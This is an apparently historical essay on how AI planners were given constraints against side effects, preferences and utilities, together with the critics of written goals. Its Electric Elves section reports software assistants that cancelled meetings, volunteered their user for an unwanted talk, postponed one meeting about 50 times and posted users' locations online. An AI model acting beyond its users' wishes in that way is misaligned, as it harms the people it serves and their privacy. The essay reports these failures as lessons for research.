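To enforce dont-disturb, the planner tests each action before adding it to a plan. For every effect E of the action and every constraint C, a function called violation computes when E would make C false. It returns "true" if E always makes C false, "false" if E never does, and otherwise the condition under which it does. For example, if C is P ∨ Q (at least one of P and Q is true) and the action makes P false, C is violated only if Q is also false, so the function returns ¬Q.

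If the result is anything but "false", the planner has four possible repairs.

| Repair | When the planner can use it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action unchanged |
| Confront | The action has the effect only under some condition S | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that S be false when the agent performs it |
| Evade | The effect breaks the constraint only under some condition R | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that ensures R is false afterwards |
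| Refuse | Always | Rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal |

Weld and Etzioni worked through the deletion of a file called *paper.tex*. The user has told the softbot to reduce disk use and has given it the constraint

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

This means that any file that exists or has a copy on tape must continue to satisfy at least one of these conditions. At the start, *paper.tex* exists but has no copy on tape. The planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", whose effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning the file no longer exists. This would break the constraint unless the file is on tape, so the violation function returns ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex).

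The planner can't disavow the effect, because *paper.tex* exists at the start, or confront it, because "rm" deletes the file unconditionally. But it can evade the harm by ensuring that *paper.tex* is on tape after the deletion. It does this through goal regression, which works backwards from what should be true after an action to what must be true before it. Deleting a file from the disk doesn't put a copy on tape, so the copy must already be there. The planner therefore adds the subgoal written-to-tape(paper.tex), and the resulting plan is to archive *paper.tex* and then delete it. If the softbot has no way to archive the file, the planner must refuse the deletion and look for something else to remove, such as a file that is already on tape.

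If the push broke the dishes only when the floor was bare, the household robot could use confrontation. The planner would add the subgoal that the floor not be bare when the dishes fall, and the robot might lay down a mattress before the push. This plan satisfies dont-disturb(whole(d)), but it leaves the dishes on the floor, because the constraint protects them only from breaking.

Planners of the time already checked whether a new action would undo a condition that another part of the plan relied on, and if so they reordered the steps or added a subgoal. Weld and Etzioni extended these checks to conditions that matter to the user even though the plan doesn't need them. They noted that Wilensky had discussed a precursor of dont-disturb under the heading of goal conflict, and that Luria's 1988 thesis had discussed it more extensively. Weld and Etzioni added an exact definition, a method that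 fitted standard planners, and an estimate of how much computation it would need.

Their approach also differs from Luria's in what a person has to write. He attached a concern to a plan that might threaten the user's files, whereas one dont-disturb constraint applies to every command. If somebody adds a command that erases files, the constraint covers it immediately, provided the command's description includes the erasure. But Luria could give a concern a degree, and the program could pass on a moderate concern as a warning, whereas a dont-disturb constraint allows no exceptions, however minor the harm.

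### What the test costs

Luria had thought it impractical to check every effect against everything the user cares about. Weld and Etzioni's test checks every effect, but only against the constraints someone has written, and each check is simple. Checking an action with e elementary effects against a constraint with c elementary conditions takes time at most proportional to e × c. With 10 effects and 5 conditions, that means about 50 comparisons. For this limit to hold, the constraints must be in a standard form, as a list of "or" statements that must all be true.

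The repairs are usually quick to compute as well. Refusing an action takes a fixed amount of time, and disavowing an effect takes time proportional to the size of the starting state's description. The time evasion takes depends on the goal regression.

These figures cover only the extra work on each plan the program considers. The total also depends on how many plans it has to consider, which Weld and Etzioni found harder to estimate. Refusing actions can speed up the search by leaving fewer possibilities to explore, but it can also rule out all the short plans and force the program to look for a much longer one, or even to search forever. Confrontation and evasion add subgoals that need plans of their own. So although the program can detect potential harm quickly, it may still take a long time to find a safe plan.

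The rule for disavowal, taken literally, also contains a mistake. Suppose an old paper exists only on tape, and the user wants the tape wiped and no additional files on the disk. Wiping the tape would break the constraint about tapes and files, so the planner first copies the paper to disk. It then considers deleting the copy. Deleting it would leave the paper off the disk, which was already true at the start, so the planner disavows this effect. The plan leaves the paper in neither place, which the definition of dont-disturb forbids, because "on tape or on disk" was true of the paper at the start and is false at the end. The mistake is easily corrected by having the planner disavow an effect only if the relevant instance of the whole constraint was false at the start.

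### Why the constraints can't contradict one another

Constraints that require something to be true throughout a plan can conflict. One might require every file in a directory to be readable, while another requires some of those files to be private. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that no procedure can determine in every case whether a set of constraints written in first-order logic is consistent.

Dont-disturb constraints avoid this problem because they require only that the agent not create new violations. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all of them, however many there are. If someone tells it never to make a private file readable and never to make a readable file private, it can't change who may read any file.

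Weld and Etzioni illustrated this by applying dont-disturb to the contradictory sentence P(x) ∧ ¬P(x). They regarded this as legal and took it to mean that the agent must not change whether P is true of anything. That reading is right if each half counts as a separate constraint. But applying their definition to the whole sentence gives a constraint with no effect, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

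The guarantee is useful when several people give instructions to the same agent, since no one has to check whether the instructions are compatible. However, it doesn't ensure that the agent can still do anything worthwhile. If an owner protects the contents of both the disk and the tapes, the softbot may refuse every request for more space, because the constraints are compatible with each other but not with the goal.

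### Cleaning up afterwards

For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then uses the violation function to find what the plan's actions have disturbed, and adds a cleanup goal for each of these that was in order at the start. If it can't achieve one of these goals, it drops that goal and tries the next.

Wiping crumbs off a counter may dirty a clean floor, so the planner has to check its cleanup actions for new messes too. It can then add a step to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

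This method can miss a tidy plan. Suppose there are two ways to achieve the goal, and only one of them makes a mess that can't be cleaned up. The first phase ignores tidiness, so it may choose the messy way, and the second phase then can't fix it. The planner could go back and try the other way, but Weld and Etzioni feared that this might lead to a search through all possible plans.

They reported that the problem hadn't arisen in the cases they had investigated, and gave two reasons. Most actions in a file system or a kitchen are reversible, partly because people have arranged these places to be easy to keep tidy. Cleanup goals also rarely interfere with one another, so a planner can usually deal with them in any order once it has achieved the main goal. To print a compressed file, for example, the planner uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again. When both conditions hold,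 the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

The evidence for this is thin. Weld and Etzioni don't say how many cases they looked at, and the second reason is partly a conjecture. The paper contains definitions, a planning method, an analysis of how much computation it needs and worked examples, but no experiments, such as a comparison of how often a planner causes damage with and without the constraints. They presented the paper mainly as an attempt to draw attention to the problem, and didn't claim that their constraints were the right way to describe harm.

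### What the constraints leave out

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. They thought the most important open question was how to relax the first two assumptions. If the softbot wrongly records that *paper.tex* is already on tape, the constraint won't prevent it from deleting the only copy. The same can happen if another user wipes the tape after the softbot makes its backup.

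The action descriptions must also list every indirect effect, such as the spoon moving with its cup, because the method doesn't allow general laws. A constraint can't prevent a change that the description omits. Weld and Etzioni called this requirement "unpalatable" but standard in planning.

Somebody also has to write the constraints. The forms dont-disturb and restore can apply in any domain, but a constraint written with them, like the penalty for breaking a vase, protects only what its author has thought of. A constraint about LaTeX files doesn't protect photographs. A broad constraint can cover many cases, as the one about tape copies covers every file on the disk, but a broader constraint may also rule out a larger number of useful actions.

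A strict ranking also leaves no way to weigh a small harm against a large benefit. A dont-disturb constraint against staining children's teeth would be as rigid as MYCIN's tetracycline rule. A restore constraint would be too weak, because any order to treat an infection would override it. Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory, but didn't offer an answer.

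They had a similar problem with resources, which an agent often has to consume. One can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, as they put it, so a constraint against breaking eggs would be absurd, but a robot that breaks three dozen for one omelette has done harm. They suggested a third kind of constraint, min-consume, which would tell the agent to use as little of something as possible. However, to find the most economical plan, the agent might have to examine every plan that achieves the goal, and they had designed their constraints to avoid such a search.

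Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can't express that part of the law. Weld and Etzioni suggested specifying in each constraint whose actions it covers. With "self", the agent would watch only its own actions. With "Sam", it would also clean up after Sam and try to stop him from doing damage, and with "everyone", it would do the same for everybody.

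They saw several objections to their own suggestion. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to achieve, so it might undo his work or put away his tools while he is still using them. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. Without complete information, it might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone is about to do something dangerous.

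## The planners' second answer: preferences, utilities and asking the user

Weld and Etzioni kept the ordinary goal and put limits around it. Other planning researchers objected to the goal itself, because it sorts outcomes into two classes and treats everything within a class alike. A planner with the goal *table-clear* has no reason to put the dishes in the cupboard rather than break them, or to clear half the table if it can't clear all of it.

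*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) illustrated this with an old AI example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them quickly or slowly, the bananas may be good or bad, and it may slip on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. But anyone who judges the monkey only by whether it has bananas will find nothing irrational in what it did.

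Most planning research of the period treated every plan that reached the goal as equally good. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) surveyed three conferences held between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that described planning algorithms and clearly defined success. Of these, 55 used this standard.

### A goal as a preference, other things equal

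Wellman and Doyle wanted to keep goals, which are useful for guiding a search, but to define them by what an agent prefers. They described each outcome by its attributes. One attribute is whether the proposition γ is true, and β stands for all the others. Then γ is a goal if, for every β,

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β)

whenever both outcomes are possible. The symbol ≽ means "is at least as desirable as". In words, making γ true is never worse if everything else stays the same.

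Suppose the table-clearing robot's owner cares only about whether the table is clear and whether the dishes are whole. If *table-clear* is a goal in this sense, she likes a clear table at least as much as a cluttered one, provided the dishes are in the same condition in both cases. But the definition doesn't rank a clear table with broken dishes against a cluttered one with whole dishes, so it gives the robot no reason to push the dishes off, even though doing so fully achieved the goal in STRIPS.

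The definition doesn't rule out the push either. If *whole* is a second goal, putting the dishes away is the best outcome, but the robot still can't compare pushing them off with leaving them where they are. If the cupboard is jammed, those are its only choices. Wellman and Doyle concluded that goals can't be the sole basis for rational action, and that somebody also has to specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another.

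Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the author describes the outcomes. In another of their examples, a person would rather be out of the rain than in it, and prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and go without one otherwise. If the attributes are "wearing a raincoat" and "in the rain", neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because which one the person prefers depends on whether they are in the rain.

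An author could also describe the same four outcomes with three attributes: whether the person is wearing a raincoat, whether he is out of the rain with one on, and whether he is out of the rain without one. If he takes off his coat when he is out of the rain, the second and third attributes change too, so other things are not equal. The only comparison left is between wearing and not wearing a raincoat in the rain. He prefers to wear one there, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. The opposite choice of attributes makes going without one a goal, even though his wishes are the same.

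Wellman and Doyle suggested making the goal conditional on rain or looking for a more fundamental one, such as being dry. Either way, whoever writes the goal has to notice that the wish depends on circumstances, and experts left conditions of this kind out of MYCIN's rules.

The definition also exposed a problem with splitting a goal of the form "A and B" into two subgoals, as planners often do. Wanting both together doesn't imply wanting either alone. For example, a surgeon wants the patient under anaesthetic and the operating theatre ready, but if the theatre isn't ready, the anaesthetic only does harm. A planner that achieves the first subgoal and then fails at the second may leave things worse than before.

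### Utilities for deadlines and partial success

Haddawy and Hanks went further and assigned numerical values to outcomes. They wanted to express everyday instructions that a plain goal can't, such as finishing by noon if possible but accepting a slight delay, or fetching three library books but bringing two if the third is unavailable.

A utility function gives a number to each complete course of events, and the planner chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, the average weighted by probability. An ordinary goal corresponds to a utility of 1 if it holds at the end and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, Haddawy and Hanks's function for an agent with n goals is

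U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + k_R U_R.

Each of the terms U_1 to U_n measures how far the agent has satisfied one goal, U_R measures its use of resources such as fuel, and the k's are weights. The agent can get partial credit for a goal. If the goal is to have block B on a red block by noon, putting it on a red block might score 1, putting it on a block of another colour 0.7, and not putting it on anything 0.

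In Haddawy and Hanks's example of delivering tomatoes to a warehouse, the value of a delivery falls steadily to zero over the 40 minutes after the deadline. With their figures multiplied by 82 to remove the fractions, a ton is worth 40 points at the deadline and one point less for each minute it is late. They compared two plans that each deliver two tons.

| | Possible results | Expected points |
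|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50%: both tons on time (80 points); 50%: one on time, one a minute late (79 points) | 79.5 |
| Plan 2 | 40%: both tons on time (80 points); 60%: both a minute late (78 points) | 78.8 |

Plan 1 is slightly better. The advantage over an ordinary goal is clearer with a third plan, which has a 55% chance of delivering both tons on time and a 45% chance of delivering nothing. A planner that maximised only the chance of delivering both tons on time would choose this plan, even though its expected score is only 44.

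The formula assumes that the value of satisfying one goal doesn't depend on how far the agent satisfies the others. If a truck has to be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., and neither is any use alone, the author must treat the two as a single goal.

Unlike Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, weights can express that a small harm is acceptable for a large enough benefit. But a wrong weight can be hard to notice. Suppose the robot's owner gives a clear table 1 point and whole dishes 10. Putting the dishes away in the cupboard then scores 11, leaving them on the table 10 and pushing them off 1. If she enters 0.5 for the dishes by mistake, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The robot will still put the dishes away, so she won't see anything wrong until the cupboard is locked and the robot pushes them off the table.

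Haddawy and Hanks proposed to get the numbers by asking people to compare gambles. In the tomato example, the user considers a gamble that has probability p of delivering a tenth of a ton in every one of the 40 minutes, and otherwise delivers nothing. He must name the p that makes this gamble exactly as attractive as a single certain delivery of a tenth of a ton at the deadline. Their imaginary user answers 2/41. Few real users seem likely to manage this. With n goals, the planner needs two functions for each goal, at least one for resources, and n + 1 weights. Haddawy and Hanks thought people could reasonably supply all this, but acknowledged that their judgement was subjective.

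The other drawback is the one Weld and Etzioni had feared, that the planner must search for the best plan instead of any plan that works. In *Utility-Directed Planning*, Williamson and Hanks argued that the search could still be manageable if the utility function kept some of the structure of goals. Their planner, PYRRHUS, calculates the best score that an unfinished plan could still reach and discards the plan if it has already found one that scores higher. In tests based on 13 cargo-delivery problems, finding the best plan was easier than finding any workable plan when the deadline was too early to meet, but harder when the deadline was late.

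Haddawy's planner DRIPS, which also handles uncertainty, found the best of 41 tomato plans after calculating the expected utility of only 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89% without evaluating them individually. These results suggest that Weld and Etzioni were too pessimistic about the computation, at least for utility functions with a convenient structure. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) described the aim of this line of research, decision-theoretic planning, as finding plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals.

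### Conditions on the whole course of a plan

An ordinary goal also covers only the final state. Planning researchers share problems in a notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long extended it for the 2006 International Planning Competition. Their version, PDDL3, lets an author set conditions on the states a plan passes through, for example that the dishes are always whole or that the cupboard is open at most once. An author can also mark a condition as a preference, which a plan may violate at a set penalty. The planner then tries to keep the total penalty low.

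PDDL3 therefore allows both strict limits and trade-offs, but the author has to decide which conditions are strict and how large the penalties should be. A strict "always" condition must hold from the initial state onward, whereas dont-disturb protects only what was in order at the start. An author who overlooks this difference can make a problem unsolvable, for example by requiring that every dish always be whole when one is already chipped.

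Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied the simple case where a dangerous or highly undesirable condition φ must be false throughout the plan. The obvious method is to discard any state where φ is true. But the planner can still waste a lot of time exploring harmless-looking states from which it can't reach the goal without making φ true. For instance, if the robot has locked the cupboard and lost the key, no dishes are broken yet, but pushing them off may be the only way left to clear the table.

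Steinmetz and colleagues developed two ways to recognise such states early. One learns from failures during the search, and the other uses a simplified version of the problem to show that φ can no longer be avoided. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than simply discarding bad states or rewriting the problem so that an ordinary planner could handle it. They make avoid conditions more practical for large problems, but a person still has to write φ.

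### The Electric Elves

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute tried a different way of finding out what people want, by asking them when a decision came up. They gave themselves software assistants called the Electric Elves. Each assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, could reschedule its user's meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give research presentations. *Electric Elves* (2008), a later article on what went wrong, reports that almost a dozen assistants ran continuously from June to December 2000.

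Friday often lacked information about what its user intended, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version learned when to ask. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two sets of rules, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask. Users supplied only examples and didn't have to write any goals or weights.

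This version would wait indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. Once the assistants were running around the clock, this led to what Scerri and colleagues call "some dramatic failures". Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and, on another occasion, volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. In both cases it had generalised too far from its examples. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit had run out and it had to act.

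Another Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total delay of about four hours. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule did not reflect the nuisance to everyone else.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

The researchers then had Friday weigh the cost of a mistake against the costs of asking and waiting. In their model, the value of a decision made at time t is

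EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t),

where EQ is the expected quality of the decision, which depends on both the chance of a mistake and how bad it would be, and W is the cost of keeping people waiting. Friday compares whole strategies, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to give her more time, and deciding for itself only if she still hasn't replied.

Suppose Friday would be wrong one time in five, and a mistake would lose 50 points. If it decides immediately, the expected loss is 10 points. Asking loses 2 points for the interruption, and there is a 70% chance of a reply, which we can assume is correct. If no reply comes, Friday loses another 4 points for keeping people waiting and still has to decide for itself. The expected loss from asking is therefore 2 + 0.3 × (4 + 10) = 6.2 points, so it should ask. If a mistake would lose only 15 points, the expected loss is 3 points from deciding immediately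 and 4.1 from asking, so it should decide immediately.

Friday made these calculations with a Markov decision process, a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and with what reward. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. Its designers had to assign numbers to how much the user's presence was worth, how bad it was to keep people waiting, and how much more intrusive a phone message was than a box on the user's screen. They handled repeated postponements more bluntly, by effectively forbidding Friday to reschedule a meeting four or more times.

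The effect of changing a number wasn't always easy to predict. In experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that an agent could act on its own more often when the cost of rescheduling was very low or very high than when it was in between. Someone who raised that cost to make Friday more cautious might therefore find that it consulted her less.

Scerri and colleagues recognised that users knew things about their own habits that the designers didn't, but probably couldn't express them as rewards and probabilities. They therefore let users add strict constraints. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask before acting in certain situations. The program worked backwards from these constraints. If they ruled out every action in some state, Friday had to avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead to it, however small the chance.

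Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, presented this combination of costs and constraints as a direct answer to Weld and Etzioni. They defined four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour, and proved that their planning algorithm enforces them correctly. Like Weld and Etzioni's agent, theirs obeys strict limits, but within them it can compare the costs of its options, including asking a person.

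Scerri and colleagues, who built the system and used it themselves, report that the new version made many thousands of decisions over several months, and they judged these consistently sensible. The 2008 article lists privacy and social norms among the issues the project hadn't anticipated. Friday tracked its user's location and posted it on a web page, and the reward function for meetings had no term for privacy.

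Later researchers looked for ways to ask fewer questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* considers an agent that can't do its job using only the side effects it knows to be safe. The agent asks the user about as few of the others as possible before it either finds a safe way to act or proves that there isn't one. The user doesn't have to list everything she cares about in advance or put numbers on it. But the agent can ask only about changes that its model represents. If the table-clearing robot's model has no fluent for breakage, the robot can ask only whether the dishes may go on the floor, and its owner might say yes because she imagines it will set them down gently.

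## The critics' view: no written goal can carry its context

Several critics of symbolic AI thought that people can misunderstand any written goal as easily as the robot's question about the floor. The planners and knowledge engineers had treated missing conditions as gaps to fill with more constraints, weights, facts or questions. The critics objected that people understand a sentence by relating it to their situation. They argued that adding sentences doesn't capture the situation, because people have to interpret the new sentences the same way.

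### Rules for applying rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most general version of this case in essays from 1965 onwards and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people don't find out what matters in a situation by consulting rules, because each rule would need another rule for recognising when it applies.

Somebody could repair MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children by adding an exception for a child in mortal danger when no other drug is available. The program would then need a rule for what counts as mortal danger, and another for whether a drug is "available" if the nearest supply is two hours away. A physician has to stop asking such questions somewhere. According to Dreyfus, she can stop without a final rule that specifies how to apply it, because she is already involved in the situation and her needs and experience make some things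 stand out as important.

In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson tried to contain the problem by dividing everyday life into typical situations. Each had a "script" of what normally happens, such as a restaurant script or a birthday party script. But a program with scripts still has to recognise which one applies, for example at a birthday party in a restaurant.

### Two people and a photocopier

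The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had Dreyfus on her thesis committee, looked for this difficulty in a real machine. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a Xerox report that became a book in 1987, Suchman (1985) argued that plans are resources people use in acting and don't determine what they do. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain. A shopping list specifies the intended result, but the shopper still has to find the right aisles and choose between brands.

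Xerox's photocopiers had more functions than many customers could use. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) recounts that early responses included more detailed instructions. These often threatened to overwhelm people, and someone is said to have proposed a second set to explain the first. The company instead tried an "expert help system", which asked a few questions about the job, selected a plan and displayed the steps one at a time. Sensors detected some of the user's actions, such as putting paper in a tray, and the system treated each expected change as a sign that she had completed the step.

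Suchman videotaped people using it for the first time, often in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was going on. In one recording, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. The display showed an instruction to put all their originals in the document handler, but they put in only the first page, as they would have with an older copier. The sensors registered a document, so the system displayed the instruction to press Start, and the machine made four copies of that page.

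"So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. The display showed that the copies had been made, which she took as a yes, so she replaced the first page with the second. The system still needed her to empty the handler to finish the job, and it kept displaying the instruction to remove the original, which she thought she had done.

A single page satisfied the instruction about "all" the originals, whether that page was the whole document or one of three. A designer could add a check for this, and Suchman accepted that some misunderstandings would be easy to test for. But a person standing beside the copier would have recognised the mistake from the question, whereas the system had no access to anything the pair said.

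Suchman also doubted that designers could solve the problem by writing down all the background knowledge. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had asked students to report a short conversation on the left side of a page and to write on the right what the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the more laborious the task became, until the students complained that it was impossible. In her view, every explanation created more to explain, so the students weren't copying out an existing stock of assumptions. She quoted an example from Dreyfus, who doesn't think about whether the floor continues when he dashes out of his office but, if asked, would say he had believed it did. If assumptions are often like this, the robot's owner has no complete list of conditions in her head for an interviewer to extract.

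The study is stronger evidence about plans than about goals. Suchman's opening example of action without a plan is the navigators of Truk, in the Pacific, who couldn't describe their course but had a clear goal and could point to their destination at any moment. However, she added that people often recognise what they wanted only when they come across it, and nobody can write down a goal of that kind beforehand.

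### Water in the refrigerator

Terry Winograd built one of the best-known symbolic programs, which followed English instructions in a simulated world of blocks. He later rejected the assumptions behind it. Winograd and Flores (1986) argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that people rely on a shared background to understand one another's requests, and that nobody can state this background in full.

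In their best-known example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. She can't find it, then learns that it is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true but useless if she is thirsty, though it might help if she were worried about damp. A programmer could require liquid water in a drinkable quantity, but then the meltwater in the drip tray might count.

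A planner would have the same difficulty. If its goal were for some object to be water and to be in the refrigerator, and its domain model recorded that eggplants contain water, it could achieve the goal by putting an eggplant there.

McCarthy (1986) wrote that he especially liked the question about the water. He defended the approach that Winograd and Flores attacked, but admitted that some of their examples were problems for the existing formalisms. He thought solving them would require extending nonmonotonic reasoning considerably, and perhaps representing contexts in logic, which he had recently been studying.

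His answer was only a proposal in 1986, but it shows that the example need not end the logicists' research programme. A program also doesn't need the whole background to answer one question. It needs to know that the person asking is thirsty, and the difficulty is working out that this is the relevant fact.

### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it. The system was new, international tensions weren't particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't predicted.

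Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in the same Xerox laboratory as Suchman, asked in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) whether a mathematical proof could have prevented the false alarm. He was criticising program verification, in which computer scientists prove that a program meets its specification. Both the program and the specification describe the world using a simplified model. A proof shows that the two descriptions agree, but not that the model fits the world. If the model leaves out the moon, a program can meet its specification and still report a moonrise as an attack.

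Specifications can also fail within the model. Smith imagined a program for factoring a number C, specified to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7, and it returns 1 and 14. The program provably meets its specification, so the author changes the specification to exclude 1. The program could now return −1 and −14. If the author then requires both numbers to be greater than 1, there is no valid answer for 13, because it is prime, so the author also has to decide what the program should do with primes.

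Specifications outside mathematics leave out more. A buyer might specify a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses no more than 200 watts and has a volume of half a cubic metre. Smith pointed out that a cool plastic bag could meet this specification, as could a refrigerator that throws out projectiles when someone opens the door, and neither would satisfy the buyer. The specification is also too strict, since a good refrigerator will violate it if the buyer unplugs the appliance or runs a toaster inside. Contracts between people work despite such flaws because the parties read them with common sense.

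Smith saw some value in proofs, because trying to construct one often exposes careless thinking about the model, but he thought "relative consistency" was a more honest name for the result than correctness. Testing a program in a simulation doesn't remove the difficulty, because the simulation is based on a model too. Only real-world use tests whether the model is good enough, and nobody could test a missile defence system that way without a nuclear attack.

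Others have taken up the argument. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* applied it to expert systems, because they depend on somebody describing all the relevant circumstances beforehand. The software safety specialist Nancy Leveson later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", as quoted in egdaylight's blog post on Smith's paper. If she is right, these accidents mostly happen because software does what its specification requires.

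### Decisions that machines shouldn't make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected on moral grounds. In the 1960s he wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people credited it with understanding.

In an experiment by Garfinkel, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found sensible advice in the replies. If two answers conflicted, they might decide that the counsellor had learned more between the two answers. Suchman took this as support for Weizenbaum's view that the human user does the work that makes DOCTOR seem intelligent.

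In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks, such as the work of judges and psychotherapists, from computers even if computers can perform them. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life.

A perfect specification wouldn't answer Weizenbaum's objection. Even if a court could write down everything a just sentence depends on, and a program applied it without error, he would still see something wrong with letting the program pass sentence, because nobody with a human understanding of punishment would have made the choice.

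His argument is less helpful about where to draw the line, since human judges can be tired or prejudiced, and a program that only advises them leaves the choice to them. A human decision may not involve much judgement either. Smith wrote that people should be uneasy about a plan to let a computer decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and for very similar reasons about giving a person the same few seconds.

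### Papert's answer to Dreyfus

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied to Dreyfus's early essays four years before the book came out. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) said he was concerned with the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. He was scathing about Dreyfus's facts and logic, and noted that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

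One of the passages he attacked is about context. Dreyfus had argued that each word contributes to the meaning of the context, which in turn determines the words. So "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate", and the computer is caught in a circle. Papert replied that the same reasoning would make it impossible to solve

x + y = 101
x − y = 99,

because x depends on y and y on x. Yet adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

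Dreyfus saw a similar circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the possible replies, which depend on whether other pieces are in danger. Papert answered that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. They can define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 as 1. The factorial of 3 is then 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 6. The calculation stops at 0 because the factorial of 0 doesn't depend on another factorial.

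Dreyfus had also claimed that human players define danger only as precisely as the decision requires, and that computers can't do this. Papert saw no reason why a program couldn't use a partial definition too. If Dreyfus meant that people never misjudge how much precision they need, he was wrong. Papert accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy", declaring a procedure impossible because one can't imagine how to carry it out.

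These replies refute the claim that such circles make the task impossible. They also weaken the argument about rules for applying rules, because a computer carries out its basic instructions without consulting further rules, just as the factorial calculation stops at 0. But in Papert's example somebody has already supplied everything relevant in two equations, whereas the person who asks about water has not, so Dreyfus's question about how to find what is relevant remains. Papert himself called ambiguity in speech, vision and written language a serious practical problem, and complained only that Dreyfus had done nothing to explain it.

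The dispute has recently revived, with sceptics of today's AI citing Dreyfus as a prophet. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* criticises the rediscovery for having "the tone of a conspiracy theory" and points readers to Papert's reply.

### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, conceded much more to the critics than Papert did. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists several requirements for a well-structured problem, including a definite test for a solution and a way to represent every state the solver might consider. Simon thought the world hardly ever presents such problems, and that people give ill-structured problems their structure when preparing them for a problem solver. Even chess only partly qualifies, because a program has to rely on an approximate score, as Samuel's checkers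 player did, and reassess the game after each of its opponent's moves.

Simon's example of designing a house is a clearer case. The client mentions the size of the family, a budget and perhaps the number of rooms. Nobody can write a complete test for a good house from this, or list every material and structure the architect might consider.

The architect can still begin. The idea of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, and the structure brings to mind the utilities, including heating. The architect does not need to recall until then that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, or look up how much heat the walls will lose. At any moment the architect is working on a small problem with fairly clear requirements, though nobody has stated the requirements for the whole house.

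Simon proposed that a machine could work in the same way. One part would solve the current small problem, while another would detect familiar features and retrieve goals, constraints and alternatives from a large memory. A robot could similarly use new information from its surroundings to correct its model whenever an action had an unexpected result. Winograd's program never had to correct its model, because its description of the blocks was complete and accurate.

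He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The leadership specified general features such as speed and armour. Specialists then added requirements for guns, engines, torpedoes and signalling as the design reached them, and settled conflicts at conferences. About fourteen departments worked on the final details, so the navy's experts served as its memory. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) likewise described designers as finding and reformulating goals as they work.

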